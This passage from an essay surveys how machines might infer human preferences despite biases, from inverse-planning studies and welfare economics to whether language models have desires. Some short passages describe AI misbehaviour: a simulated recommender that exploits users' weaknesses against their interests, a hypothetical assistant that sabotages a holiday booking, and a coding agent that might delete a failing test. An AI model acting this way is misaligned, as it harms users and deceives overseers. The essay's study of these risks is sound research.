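| Simulated person | Program assumes she is optimal | Program assumes Boltzmann rationality | Program learns planner from known rewards | Program learns planner from a rational start |
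|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive discounter with random noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident with random noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. However, every method in the table planned with a neural network, which planned imperfectly. When the researchers replaced the network with an almost exact calculation that assumed an optimal person, the score for an optimal person rose to 98.1. The same calculation scored 96.1 for the naive discounter, better than either learned planner, even though it wrongly assumed she chose optimally. An observer can often identify the best square if the person eventually reaches it, even without understanding her route.

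Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was small compared with the loss from using a network. That is less clear for people who make random errors, since the exact calculation scored only 8.7 for a Boltzmann-rational person, while both learned planners scored above 91. All of these people were simulated, and real people may well have different biases in different tasks.

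The researchers also tried adjusting the planner and the rewards together without the rational start. The average score for inferring rewards fell to 2.6, but this version best predicted how people would move when the walls changed and the rewards stayed the same. It predicted 72 per cent of an optimal person's moves, against 64 per cent with the rational start. Its score for inferring rewards was the same for every type of person, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore the rewards, like Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. An engineer who chose a program only by its predictions would therefore have chosen the one that was worst at inferring what people wanted.

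Both anchors therefore bring in information that behaviour doesn't supply. Using known rewards requires already knowing what people want in thousands of cases, and starting from rationality requires assuming that people usually do roughly what is good for them. Once a bias is known, it can help us infer what someone wants. Chan and colleagues give the example of a walker near a hole. A rational walker avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, while an optimistic one heads for the reward she likes better, so her path reveals her preference.

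### People who plan only a little way ahead

Children as young as 18 months will help an adult after watching him try and fail to do something. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues tried to give a machine the same ability. They assume that people fail mainly because planning is hard. In their model, a person looks a limited way ahead, settles on a promising partial plan, carries it out and then plans again.

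They model this as a search with a random budget. The person considers possible positions one at a time, favoring those that seem close to her goal, and stops when the budget runs out. With the settings used in most tests, it runs out after about 38 positions on average. The program observes her actions as they happen and keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted that action and extends any plan that has run out.

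One of their tests is a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one case, the agent picks up a key, sets off, then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. In another, it uses up its only key getting closer to the blue gem and can no longer reach it. The program identifies the blue gem as the goal in both cases.

Boltzmann rationality is a poor model of a walker who turns back, because it puts the randomness in each step. If her steps are random, she may quite easily undo the last few by chance, so an observer who sees her turn back learns little. If the randomness is in her planning instead, she follows a plan once she has made it, so turning back is strong evidence that she has made a new one.

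Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the agent's goal at intervals along ten routes, six of which involved a poor or failed plan. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the program's probabilities, and at 0.51 with those of a program that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The sample was very small, and the researchers call this a pilot study.

The program's advantage in finding the right goal was less consistent. Three quarters of the way through a route in the maze with gems, its best guess was correct 74 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for an ordinary Boltzmann program and 80 per cent for a Boltzmann program given the whole route in advance. In a simpler taxi game, the ordinary Boltzmann program did better, with 92 per cent against 67. On routes that five people had taken, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program was right 79 per cent of the time in the maze and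 73 per cent in a game of spelling words with blocks.

The program can choose between readings because it starts with a short list of goals, from three to twenty depending on the game, and assumes that the person is trying to reach one of them. It would not recognise a father who loses at chess on purpose. Limited planning also would not explain the woman who orders cake when she has salad in the fridge, because she does not need to search through possible plans to think of the salad.

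### Treating regret and speech as evidence

Someone who didn't eat the salad might later say that she should have. In his *Normative assumptions* posts, Armstrong adds a normative assumption about regret so that an observer can use such remarks as evidence.

His example is someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, then says whether she is happy with it. She says that she is happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone. Let α be how much more she values the sword than the phone. Let β be how much she likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" in general, with γ added to this after a sword and δ after a phone. If she is fully rational, her remarks imply that

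β + γ ≥ 0 ≥ β + δ

If she is anti-rational and always does what is worst by her own preferences, both inequalities are reversed. Neither reading gives any information about α, because she didn't choose the gift and nothing yet connects her words to α. She might prefer the phone but enjoy praising swords.

The observer now assumes that expressions of regret are accurate. It follows that α is positive, so she prefers the sword. If she later gets to pick her own gift and takes the phone, he can conclude that she has made a mistake.

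Armstrong distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own action. Someone who says "I wish it had been the sword" reveals something about her reward function, while someone who says "Why didn't I stop to think?" reveals something about her planner, because she is describing herself as partly irrational. If the woman says the latter about the cake, the assumption favours the interpretation that she prefers salad but gave in to temptation.

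But people can express regret without feeling it. *Normative assumptions* mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body, though a scientist would first need to learn which bodily states indicate regret, probably by asking people. Regrets can also conflict. After a month of salad she might wish she had ordered more cake, and an observer who trusts both regrets still can't tell which she prefers.

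An observer could go further and treat everything people say about their values as evidence. *Normative assumptions* objects that people lie, mislead and have biased opinions about themselves. A machine could learn to disregard lies from labelled examples, but whoever labelled them would already need to know what the speakers really thought.

Some normative assumptions seem too obvious to state. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions, such as a rule that moral values matter more than tastes, settle conflicts. Gorman and Armstrong think nobody could write a complete list by hand, and they suspect that programmers add such assumptions without noticing when they correct an "obvious" error or label data.

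### What agreement between people shows

People often agree about who has made a mistake, so Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that engineers base normative assumptions on these shared judgements instead of writing a list. If most people think that the walker wanted the café and gave in to temptation, the machine should infer the same.

Agreement is strong evidence when people have reached their views independently. Ten witnesses who saw an accident from different windows are better evidence than ten people who read about it in the same newspaper. People who interpret one another are more like the newspaper readers, because they belong to the same species, often share a culture, and tend to judge others by imagining themselves in the same position, as the principle of humanity recommends. If this habit led them to give too much weight to long-term plans, they would all make the same mistake,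 and asking more people wouldn't reveal it.

Comparing a program with human judges therefore tests whether it interprets behaviour as people do, not whether people are right. Evans and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

A better argument for trusting people is that they resemble the person they are judging. Someone who knows what it is like to give in to temptation has reason to suspect it in others. This helps only if she understands herself, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that she may not. People describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and they are partly blind to their own biases. Psychologists discovered many biases only recently, which would be surprising if people had a reliable sense of each other's errors.

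Researchers can sometimes check the judges' guesses against a known answer. In the maze with gems, the agent was trying to reach the blue gem, and when it turned back, the judges changed their guesses in much the same way as the program did. But the researchers had designed the agent's mistakes, so the judges saw only mistakes that another person had thought of.

An interpretationist might say that a shared prior is enough. If people's shared standards determine which interpretation is best, and so what a person prefers, the judges can't all be wrong in the way just described. This position is consistent, but it implies that where two cultures have different standards, what a person prefers depends on who is interpreting her.

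### Language models as interpreters

Language models learn from text in which people explain what others want and where they went wrong, so several research groups have tried using them as a source of common sense about behaviour. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that the usual reward model treats every difference between two answers as an equally plausible reason for choosing one of them. In the paper, language models asked to explain a choice in words reliably gave sensible reasons that suited the subject. They have therefore learned which reasons are likely, but a sensible reason may not be the one that led the person to choose.

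*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a way to combine a language model with the kind of reasoning Evans and colleagues used. The language model generates preferences a person might have and predicts what she would do given each one, and the program updates the probability of each preference when she acts. In one study, the researchers varied which restaurants were open and which one an agent walked towards. They compared the full method with partial versions, a language model on its own and an exact Bayesian calculation. They gave every method the same list of possible preferences, so the comparison tested how well each method updated, not whether the language model could generate the right explanation.

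Finding the right explanation is still difficult. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether models could work out a person's unstated preferences, such as always going to the sink before using a knife, from demonstrations of household tasks. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, correctly identified about 63 per cent of preferences between options and 52 per cent of preferences about the order of steps. On some scenes, all the models failed. The models that relied on images also tended to succeed on different scenes for the two kinds of preference, so they probably had not learned a general rule.

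Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge whether a rater's choice is the result of a bias. Their method takes in a question, two answers and the rater's choice. The language model estimates D, the probability that a bias affected the choice, and the program sets β for that comparison by the formula

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

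Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k is how sharply it falls. Suspicious choices then have less influence on the reward model. Because D depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose, a rater who avoids a common trap keeps her full influence.

Suppose three out of four raters choose a biased answer. If β is 1 for everyone, the biased answer's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the unbiased answer's. If the language model instead gives D as 0.9 for the three biased choices and 0.1 for the other, with k at 10 and θ at 0.5, then β is about 0.02 for each biased choice and 0.98 for the unbiased one. The unbiased answer's reward is now about 3.6 higher, although most raters rejected it.

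Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, one of 205 and the other of 30,000. One typical question describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, even though it can't be more probable than the first. The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with the adjusted β picked unbiased answers more often than one trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

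The method still needed people to say what counted as an error before it could reduce errors. The judging model was good at detecting some biases, but for others it systematically picked the correct answer as the biased one. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the judgements. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated the correct answers from the biased ones.

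That was easy in the Linda problem, because probability theory supplies the answer, but it is much harder for salad and cake. The researchers assume that a person's true preference is the one she would express without the bias, and their datasets contain questions for which this is plausible. They didn't use real raters or ask people afterwards which answer they had really wanted. Language models also learn from people's writing and, as Horter and colleagues note, pick up human biases in training, so a model used as the judge may share the errors it is meant to detect.

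Researchers have also inferred the preferences and errors of language models together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which researchers gave models personas with specified preferences and recorded their choices. A program that estimated both the preferences and the imperfections in the models' decision-making predicted new choices better than one that assumed the models pursued the specified preferences perfectly. It also did better, by a smaller margin, than one that allowed for imperfect choices but kept the specified preferences. The models may therefore have acted on slightly different preferences from the ones they were given. But Shah and colleagues' results show that a program can predict behaviour well and still be badly wrong about preferences, so the better predictions are weak evidence that the models'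 preferences differed.

### Knowing people's weaknesses without their values

A program that learns a person's biases can use them to help her or to take advantage of her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that machines will learn to infer what someone wanted from a failed attempt, but they also warn that governments, armies and security companies are likely to use mature versions of such technology for manipulation or surveillance. Gorman and Armstrong argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values.

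They illustrate this with a simulated recommendation system that chooses one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video concern what the user enjoys, and five concern tricks that work on her, such as cliffhangers. The probability that she finishes the video is

exp(−(distance from her preferences)² − (distance from her weaknesses)²)

Her own benefit depends only on her preferences and equals 10 − 100 × (distance from her preferences)². A benefit of 0 is what she would get from doing something else with her time.

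Suppose one video has a squared distance of 0.05 from her preferences and 0.70 from her weaknesses. She has a 47 per cent chance of finishing it, and watching it is worth 5 to her. A second video has a squared distance of 0.13 from both. She has a 77 per cent chance of finishing it, but watching it leaves her 3 worse off than if she had done something else. A system designed to maximise her chance of finishing will recommend the second video.

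In the simulations, a system with full information about its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of videos and left them with an average benefit of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only 46 per cent, but their average benefit was about +3. A system that began with only the users' preferences did the least harm at first, but did more as it learned their weaknesses. One that began with only their weaknesses did the most harm at first, but did less as it learned their preferences. These last two systems were equally successful at getting people to finish videos.

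Part of this result follows from the assumptions, since only a match with the user's preferences can benefit her. The systems also did harm because their goal was to have users finish videos. Modeling what the user enjoyed didn't prevent this harm once a system also modeled her weaknesses.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn people's values directly, rather than learn their biases first and then deduce their values from behaviour. This counts against Shah and colleagues' method of learning the planner first when some of the rewards are known. But a system can't learn values from behaviour without some view of people's errors, and a helper who knows nothing about temptation will bring cake to the woman. A system that learns her preferences and observes her behaviour can work out many of her weaknesses anyway.

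While a system is learning a person's preferences and biases, it matters which it learns first. A delivery app that has learned only what a customer values can sell her dinner only by offering something she will be glad she ate. If it has learned only that she orders cake when she sees a picture of it on a Tuesday evening, it can sell her cake every week without learning whether she would rather have eaten salad.

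## What to act on when behaviour fixes no single preference

The delivery app could ask the woman whether she would rather have eaten salad, but the question may have no settled answer. Many welfare economists assume that people have true preferences beneath their inconsistent choices, and that an adviser or a government should find and satisfy those preferences. Critics doubt that such preferences always exist. If the critics are right, a helper needs something else to act on.

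### Correcting choices for error

When a person's choices conflict, an economist can treat some of them as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. This is called preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on it in *Nudge* (2008), where they argue that people often choose badly because they lack attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.

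Sometimes it is easy to tell which choice is the mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the approach but accept that a household makes a mistake if it pays more than necessary for the same electricity. But in most cases nothing ranks the options as clearly as price does. In a 1990 experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers, although both groups were choosing between a mug and money. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

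In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of delivery made no difference. Again, the workers were inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show that the healthier snack was the right choice.

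The philosopher Daniel Hausman tries to say what economists are looking for when they correct choices. He says Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks bears on their value. He calls this a total comparative evaluation. It is more like a judgement than a craving, so it can be mistaken. Hausman thinks a person's preferences are good evidence of what is good for her if they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted, though he doesn't think that satisfying them is what makes her life go well. He thinks economists should try to remove distortions before relying on preferences. Nobody has a complete and consistent ranking of everything, and Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, notes that Hausman concedes the constraints of decision theory are idealisations.

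### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a shell of ordinary psychology. The economist tries to work out what this inner agent wants. But psychologists can explain why people choose the food at the front of a counter by describing what draws their attention, without adding that one way of paying attention is correct. Some economists identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind, which many psychologists distinguish from the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective part evolved later and seems mainly to assist the automatic part, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete ranking by itself.

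Their main example is Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. An improved Joe would have Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but the same feelings. If Thaler and Sunstein are right, he would choose what the real Joe truly prefers. He would know exactly how much healthier the fruit was and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he would still have to decide how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth, and there may be no formula for that. If his reasoning leaves the matter open, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front. He could make himself consistent by adopting an arbitrary ranking, but that wouldn't show that the real Joe had held it all along.

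Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions this criticism. He thinks that if Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he would really rather have fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he would also have regretted having to eat fruit if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy cake. We could ask Joe which of these attitudes reflects his true self, but his answer may also depend on whether he is at the mirror or in the cafeteria.

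### Preferences that people form when asked

Some experiments suggest that people form their preferences partly in response to the question. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

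Later the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. These students weren't playing for money, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

A likely explanation is that people asked to name a price start from the amount they could win, while people asked to choose focus more on their chances of winning. Both questions seem fair ways to find out what someone prefers, so, as Infante and colleagues point out, it is hard to say which one reveals the person's true preference.

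In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported a well-known experiment on anchoring. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security numbers as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each, under rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly. On average, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

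The students' prices still made sense relative to one another. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and his colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness. An economist who saw only one student's offers would find a sensible ranking and might conclude that the student had already known what a keyboard was worth to her.

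The students might have used the number because they didn't know what such products normally cost. To avoid this problem, Ariely and his colleagues played people an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds, then asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. They then asked both groups how much they would want to be paid to listen for different lengths of time. The 50-cent group wanted about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40 cents, although both had just heard the noise. Both groups wanted more money for listening longer.

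The size of these effects is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the experiment with ordinary goods in 2012 and found only very weak anchoring. They found none when people valued lotteries. The evidence that anchors can affect a stated price is good, but it doesn't show that people have no preferences before anyone asks.

### What a defender of true preferences can reply

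The anchoring experiments give some support to the view that people have stable preferences, since nearly all the students ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever their Social Security numbers were. A person may know which of two things she prefers without knowing what either is worth in dollars. Preference reversals are harder to explain this way, because the prices people give and the choices they make imply opposite rankings.

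A defender can also deny that true preferences require an inner agent. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes informed preferences, which a person can form with accurate information and careful judgement, from ideal ones, which she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He defends only the claim that satisfying informed preferences makes people better off. An economist can check whether a preference is well informed and reasonably consistent without claiming anything about how it was formed.

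This answers the charge that nobody has found an inner rational agent, but it doesn't always settle what a helper should do. If the woman wrongly thinks her cake is low in fat, her informed preference may differ from her choice. But if she knows what is in both dishes, ranking either salad or cake first can be informed and consistent.

Fumagalli also argues that consistent preferences tend to serve people better, partly because others can exploit someone whose preferences are circular. But a person can avoid exploitation without a consistent ranking. Infante and colleagues give the example of someone who never swaps anything. If she has a mug, she keeps it, and if she has money, she keeps that. No fixed ranking of mugs and money explains her behaviour, but no trader can take advantage of her.

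### Respecting choices without looking for preferences

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies the rival approaches by which of two principles they use to decide what is good for a person. The first is that the answer shouldn't depend on context, and the second is that the person's own choices should decide. Nobody can apply both to Joe, whose choices depend on where the cafeteria puts the cake. Economists who purify preferences give up the second principle.

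Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion values people's freedom to choose from a wide range of options, without making any claim about the preferences behind their choices. A helper who followed it would keep both salad and cake within reach. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices, and Sugden thinks economists should address those people rather than an imaginary planner who looks after them. Collins writes in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants the moral basis of economics to be what people could agree to (contractarianism) rather than what would produce the most welfare (utilitarianism).

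The criterion is less useful when a helper can't leave the choice to the person. A physician may have to treat an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to questions about risky treatments were inconsistent. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed that in such cases the physician estimate how far the patient's answers distorted probabilities and exaggerated losses, remove both effects, and then maximise expected utility.

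In Allais's example, many people choose as if the difference between a 99 per cent chance and certainty were much larger than the difference between 10 and 11 per cent. The physician would count the two differences as equal. Infante and colleagues object that these people have made no error about the probabilities, since the experimenter has just told them the probabilities. They would allow a physician to use the method to turn inconsistent answers into a decision, as long as she didn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

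### Endorsed preferences

A helper could ask people to reconsider their choices and then serve the preferences they endorse. Leonard Savage reconsidered his own choices in Allais's example. At first he made the usual pair of choices, which violated his own axioms. He then pictured all the gambles as drawings from the same 100 lottery tickets and saw that only tickets 1 to 11 made any difference in either choice. Both choices therefore depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he reversed one of his original choices and felt that he had corrected an error.

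Infante and colleagues reply that Savage added a third choice to the first two and trusted it more. Someone else might trust one of the original choices more. Savage ended up with preferences he could accept, but he may not have had them before he began to reflect.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system should give more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation. The system would assume that people use their limited time and thought sensibly, and would link their preferences to how they would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed. This would favour salad if the woman orders it after careful thought on Saturday and orders cake without thinking on Tuesday. But her thinking on Saturday may be about how to impress the other people in the queue.

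### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong expects people's preferences to be contradictory and incomplete. In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he proposes building a utility function out of pieces he calls partial preferences. For example, someone going to the cinema may imagine being there with a friend and being there alone, and prefer the first. This judgement reveals little about what else she wants, because she has considered only a small part of the world. Armstrong assumes that a person's preferences lie in mental models like these imagined visits, not in what she does or says.

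An AI system would then combine the pieces. By default, it would add together preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. Armstrong thinks people's preferences about what they are like, such as wanting to believe only what is true, are more fragile, so he would combine these in a way that avoids sacrificing too much of any one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman's wish to be disciplined has a weight of 3 and her wish to be spontaneous a weight of 2. If the system multiplied each weight by the share of evenings it gave to that wish and maximised the total, it would give every evening to discipline. If it took the square root of each share before multiplying, it would give nine evenings in thirteen to discipline and the other four to spontaneity. Many other formulas would also produce a compromise.

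The person's own views about how to settle such conflicts, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, could override these defaults. He aims for an adequate result, not an ideal one, and says the approach has failed if a small change in the procedure would lead to disaster. He is wary of methods that revise a person's values until they are consistent, because the result could be far from the values she started with. His procedure would drop preferences based on false beliefs but otherwise stay as close as possible to what she wants now. Its designers would still have to choose the defaults, and if they gave spontaneity a weight of 4 instead of 2, most of her evenings would go to spontaneity.

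### People whose parts want different things

*The self-unalignment problem* describes a person as a set of parts that want different things, together with a process that turns those wants into actions. A helper trying to do what the person wants could serve what the process produces or what the parts want, and either approach can go wrong.

Suppose she asks an AI assistant to make her more productive at work. An assistant that serves only this request might get her to stop caring about her friends, family and sport. Now suppose she asks it to book a holiday with her partner. An assistant that serves her parts might work out that, after long reflection, she would want to leave him, and then book somewhere horrible to start a quarrel.

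Meta-preferences may not solve the problem, because they can conflict too. The woman may think on Saturday that her long-term plans should come first and on Tuesday that people should enjoy themselves while they can. There may be many ways to make her preferences and meta-preferences fit together, and no obvious reason to choose one over the others.

Another approach treats the parts as separate people and looks for a policy that can't be made better for one without making another worse off. Andrew Critch proved that such a policy tends, over time, to give priority to whoever best predicts what the machine will observe. If the part of the woman that shops on Saturday expects her to eat the salad, it is wrong every week, so its wishes would gradually count for less. *The self-unalignment problem* calls this "somewhat cruel", since a part can have good values and still be bad at prediction.

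### Standards for the helper's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject satisfying preferences as the general aim of AI systems. They argue that a preference leaves out the reasons for it, and that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. In their model, a person first evaluates the options in several ways, such as how healthy and how enjoyable they are. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, if she can, and decides.

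Giving every option a single number means assuming that a person can always weigh her values against one another. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore use learned reward functions only for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs.

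They propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A delivery app, for instance, might have to deliver what customers order, avoid sending them pictures of cake on Tuesday evenings, and hide the cake menu from anyone who asks. It could follow these rules without knowing whether the woman prefers salad.

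People may find it easier to agree on rules like these than on what the woman really wants. But the rules won't cover every case, and where they don't, a good assistant presumably has to consider the user's interests. The preferences of the people who negotiate the rules may also depend on context, so the rules they agree on could depend on when and how somebody asks them.

### Salad, cake or a question

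Suppose a helper has to bring the woman dinner on Tuesday. She may prefer salad but give in to temptation, in which case salad is worth 1 to her and cake 0.6. Or she may prefer cake and buy salad only to show off, in which case cake is worth 1 and salad 0. The helper can also ask her first, but the question is a nuisance and takes 0.1 off the value she gets. The table shows how much she loses compared with getting the dinner she prefers without being asked.

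| What the helper does | Loss if she gives in to temptation | Loss if she is showing off | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves salad | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Serves cake | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Asks, and she answers correctly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Asks, and she says "salad" in either case | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Asks, and she says "cake" in either case | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Asking has the smallest worst-case loss only if her answer shows what she prefers. If she is showing off, she may say "salad" to impress the helper too. If she is struggling with temptation, she may already want the cake and say so. The helper therefore needs a normative assumption before he can treat her answer as evidence of her preference.

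He could put both dishes in front of her and let her choose. If she behaves as she usually does on a Tuesday, she will take the cake, and if she does so because she gives in to temptation, she will lose 0.4. Under Sugden's criterion, this would not count as a loss, because she had the opportunity to eat the salad.

A helper who can assign probabilities to the two explanations doesn't have to prepare for the worst case. If he thinks they are equally likely, her average loss is 0.2 if he serves cake. If he asks her and follows her answer, it is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the probability that the answer is wrong, so asking is better only if she would answer correctly more than six times in seven. He can't get these probabilities from her behaviour, since both explanations fit it.

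The calculation also assumes that a unit of value means the same under both explanations, but her choices don't fix the unit, even if they are consistent. The helper could multiply both values under the temptation explanation by 5, making salad worth 5 and cake worth 3. Serving cake could then leave her 2 units worse off, and serving salad still only 1, so salad would be the safer choice for a helper who couldn't ask.

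## Whether language models can be interpreted as having preferences

The helper who brings the woman her dinner could be a language model, and we could then ask what the model itself prefers. Suppose a user repeatedly offers a model the choice of writing a poem or checking some accounts, and it always picks the poem. The model may prefer poetry. But developers first train language models to predict the next word in a text, so it may only be continuing the conversation as similar conversations in its training text continue.

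### Explaining a model by what it wants

Interpretationists hold that the model prefers poetry if attributing that preference, along with suitable beliefs, explains its behaviour better than rival descriptions do. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) judge an explanation by how accurately it predicts, how wide a range of circumstances it covers and how easily an observer can work out its predictions.

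By this standard, an apple has no desires. Saying that it wants to reach the ground tells us as little as saying that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is, and we can predict the fall better from gravity. A person who buys coffee does have desires, because from her wish for coffee we can also predict that she will stop after several cups and want more tomorrow. Atomic physics might predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, has no desires even if it fools someone for an hour, because treating it as a table of stock replies also lets us predict its mistakes.

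Attributing beliefs to a language model can help explain and predict what it writes. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation based on the model's training data and internal weights would be correct but very hard to use. Saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor is much easier, and it predicts most of what the model will write about her. Lederman and Mahowald accept that this belief-based explanation would fail if the model kept contradicting itself about Lu. If it did so on every subject, it would have no beliefs at all.

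Lederman and Mahowald also asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for him and describe his life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something, so a library or a photocopier, which has no intentions, could not introduce one. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that the model has intentions, beliefs and desires, though they have some sympathy for the view that the new name means nothing.

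Most of these examples concern beliefs. For desires, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) points to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. A coding agent divides a task into steps, writes the code, runs tests and tries something else if they fail. An observer can predict much of this behavior by supposing that the agent wants to finish the task.

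Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memory of the last, and training seems to leave a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of one ordered set of aims. The first reason is weak, since employees also work towards goals that other people set. The second doesn't apply to every agent, because a developer can give an agent a lasting memory. The patchwork is a more serious problem, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is still open.

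Even a successful explanation of an agent's behaviour may leave it unclear what the agent wants. A coding agent may want the program to work, or only want the tests to pass. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the agent has a chance to get the remaining tests to pass by deleting one that fails.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this kind of comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. The observer assigns a starting probability to each description and updates it by Bayes' theorem, as Evans and colleagues' program does with its walkers. The observer works out how probable the behaviour would be for an agent by averaging over all the goals an agent might have, and for a device by averaging over all the rules it might follow.

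They illustrate the method with objects that move around a small grid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is equally likely to be heading for any of eight squares and takes the best step towards its goal nine times in ten. Now suppose an object takes ten best steps in a row towards one of these squares. If it is an agent, the probability of this path is at least 1/8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.044. If it is a device whose rule is equally likely to send it in any of four directions from each new square, the probability is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. An observer who began with even odds should now be almost certain that the object is an agent.

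But if all ten steps go east, a simpler device might explain them. Suppose "go east" is one of eight equally likely rules and a device follows its rule nine times in ten. The path is then about as probable for a device as for an agent, so the odds are roughly even again. The observer could learn more by putting a wall in the object's way and seeing whether the object goes around it.

The result of the interpretation depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair of goal and rule can describe any device as an agent that wants to do exactly what it does, so the observer has to assign such goals a low probability from the start. Language models are a further difficulty because they might follow the rule of writing whatever a person would write at that point in the conversation. People pursue goals, so a model that followed this rule would look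 like an agent.

### Many characters, one model

A language model can play a miser in one conversation and a spendthrift in another. A novelist can write both characters too, but we can learn her own preferences by watching her when she isn't writing. It is less clear whom or what we should watch to learn a language model's preferences.

| What the observer interprets | What counts as its behaviour | What it seems to want |
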